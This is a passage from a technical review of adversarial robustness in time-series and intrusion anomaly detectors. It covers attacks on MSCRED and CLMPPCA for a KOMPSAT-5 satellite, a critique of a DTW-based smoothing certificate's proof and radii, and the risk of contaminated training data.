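The detector CLMPPCA monitored a South Korean satellite, KOMPSAT-5. On one of the satellite's ten subsystems, PGD raised the prediction error from 0.081 to 3.391, and the attack through a substitute model raised it to 1.630. The detector's designers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, then took the detector offline to work on a defence.

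These results mostly concern false alarms. Tariq and colleagues mention hiding anomalies as another goal, but their attack increased the model's error. Under attack, the scores of MSCRED and CLMPPCA stayed above the threshold throughout, so both detectors flagged everything. To show how easily an attacker could hide a fault, researchers would need to test an attack that only lowers the score.

The F1 scores for MSCRED are also hard to interpret. Only 1.1% of its data were anomalous. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.011 and an F1 score of about 0.02, but the published recall is 0.500 and the precision is 0.485. Tariq and colleagues may have averaged the results over normal and anomalous data, but that would give an even lower F1 score. The large rise in anomaly scores is more convincing evidence of the attack than the F1 score.

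The forecasting detector, CLMPPCA, failed as clearly as the reconstruction detector, MSCRED, which again suggests that reconstruction isn't the main cause. The substitute models add little evidence of a weakness common to both, because Tariq and colleagues used a substitute of the same type as each target, with a recurrent autoencoder against MSCRED and a forecasting network against CLMPPCA. They didn't test perturbations made for one type on the other, or compare the perturbations with random noise.

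### A guarantee based on dynamic time warping

The usual norms can be a poor measure of change in a time series. Take the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and shift its peak one step earlier to get 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The Euclidean distance between the two is √2 ≈ 1.41, although the shape is the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first matches up the time steps in order, and may match one step to several, before it computes the distance:

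DTW(x, x′) = min over alignments of √Σ(xᵢ − x′ⱼ)².

Here the sum covers all matched pairs. The peaks line up, so the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is 0. A budget measured in DTW therefore lets the attacker shift and stretch a signal as well as change its values.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, developed the first certificate for such changes and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It builds on randomized smoothing, but uses the median score of many noisy copies. This avoids the error in the certificate for AdvRAD, which used the average. The method has three steps:

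1. Smoothing gives a Euclidean radius r within which the decision cannot change.
2. For each time step i, the method finds the highest and lowest values of the series within a few steps on either side. Let Δᵢ be the larger of the distances from xᵢ to these two values. A warped series can move this far without adding to a standard lower bound on the DTW distance.
3. Let R = √ΣΔᵢ² and let M be the largest Δᵢ. If r is greater than R, the certified DTW radius is e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M. Otherwise it is zero.

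The certificate is therefore weakest for signals that vary quickly, because they have a large R.

The formula appears to overstate the radius. Its proof assumes that the attacker can do best by concentrating all the change beyond the Δᵢ at a single time step. Spreading this change over all time steps in proportion to Δᵢ reaches the Euclidean radius r with a smaller value of the lower bound, so the argument supports only

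e = r − R.

Suppose a series has 50 time steps, every Δᵢ is 0.1 and r is 1. Then R is about 0.71 and M is 0.1. The published formula gives a radius of 0.61, but the proof supports only 0.29. An attack with a size between these two values might still fail, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

Some published radii are also larger than the sampling allows. With 1,000 noisy copies, a noise level of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, r cannot exceed about 1.23, even if every copy gets the same decision. The DTW radius cannot exceed r, yet Liu and colleagues report radii of up to 2.347 under these settings.

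With the published formula, the share of inputs with any guarantee ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%, depending on the detector and dataset. A guarantee means that the decision will not change, but the decision may still be wrong. The highest share came from a credit card fraud detector whose AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.300 after smoothing.

Of the three detectors tested, only TimesNet uses reconstruction. COUTA and a version of deep SVDD for time series are one-class detectors. TimesNet had a smaller average radius than deep SVDD on seven of eight datasets, so these results don't suggest that reconstruction makes certification easier.

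The certificate works with any trained detector but takes a lot of computation, since each input requires 1,000 noisy copies by default. More noise usually increases the radius and can harm detection. For COUTA on server data, raising the noise level from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the average radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but lowered the F1 score from 0.624 to 0.315.

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0. On one dataset, the attack reduced COUTA's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084 when it had no defence. Under the same attack, the score was 0.948 with their defence and 0.761 with an earlier form of smoothing. The DTW theorem can't explain this improvement, because it is only used to calculate a radius after the detector has decided. The median or the added denoising step is a more likely cause.

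### Contaminated training data

All of these attacks alter the input to a trained detector. If an attacker can add data before training, the detector may instead learn to treat an intrusion as normal. Suppose 2% of the training connections come from one type of intrusion whose features hardly vary. If the density of that intrusion peaks at 50, at a point where normal traffic has zero density, a perfect model of the mixture has a density of 0.02 × 50 = 1 there, possibly higher than for ordinary traffic. The intrusion then passes without any perturbation, so resistance to PGD offers no protection. GAN-based detectors such as ALAD and f-AnoGAN face the same risk, since the discriminator learns to accept whatever is in the training data as real. Contamination can also be accidental, because network operators rarely have traffic that they know to be clean. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised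 Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) therefore tests ALAD, DAGMM and four other detectors with different amounts of contamination.
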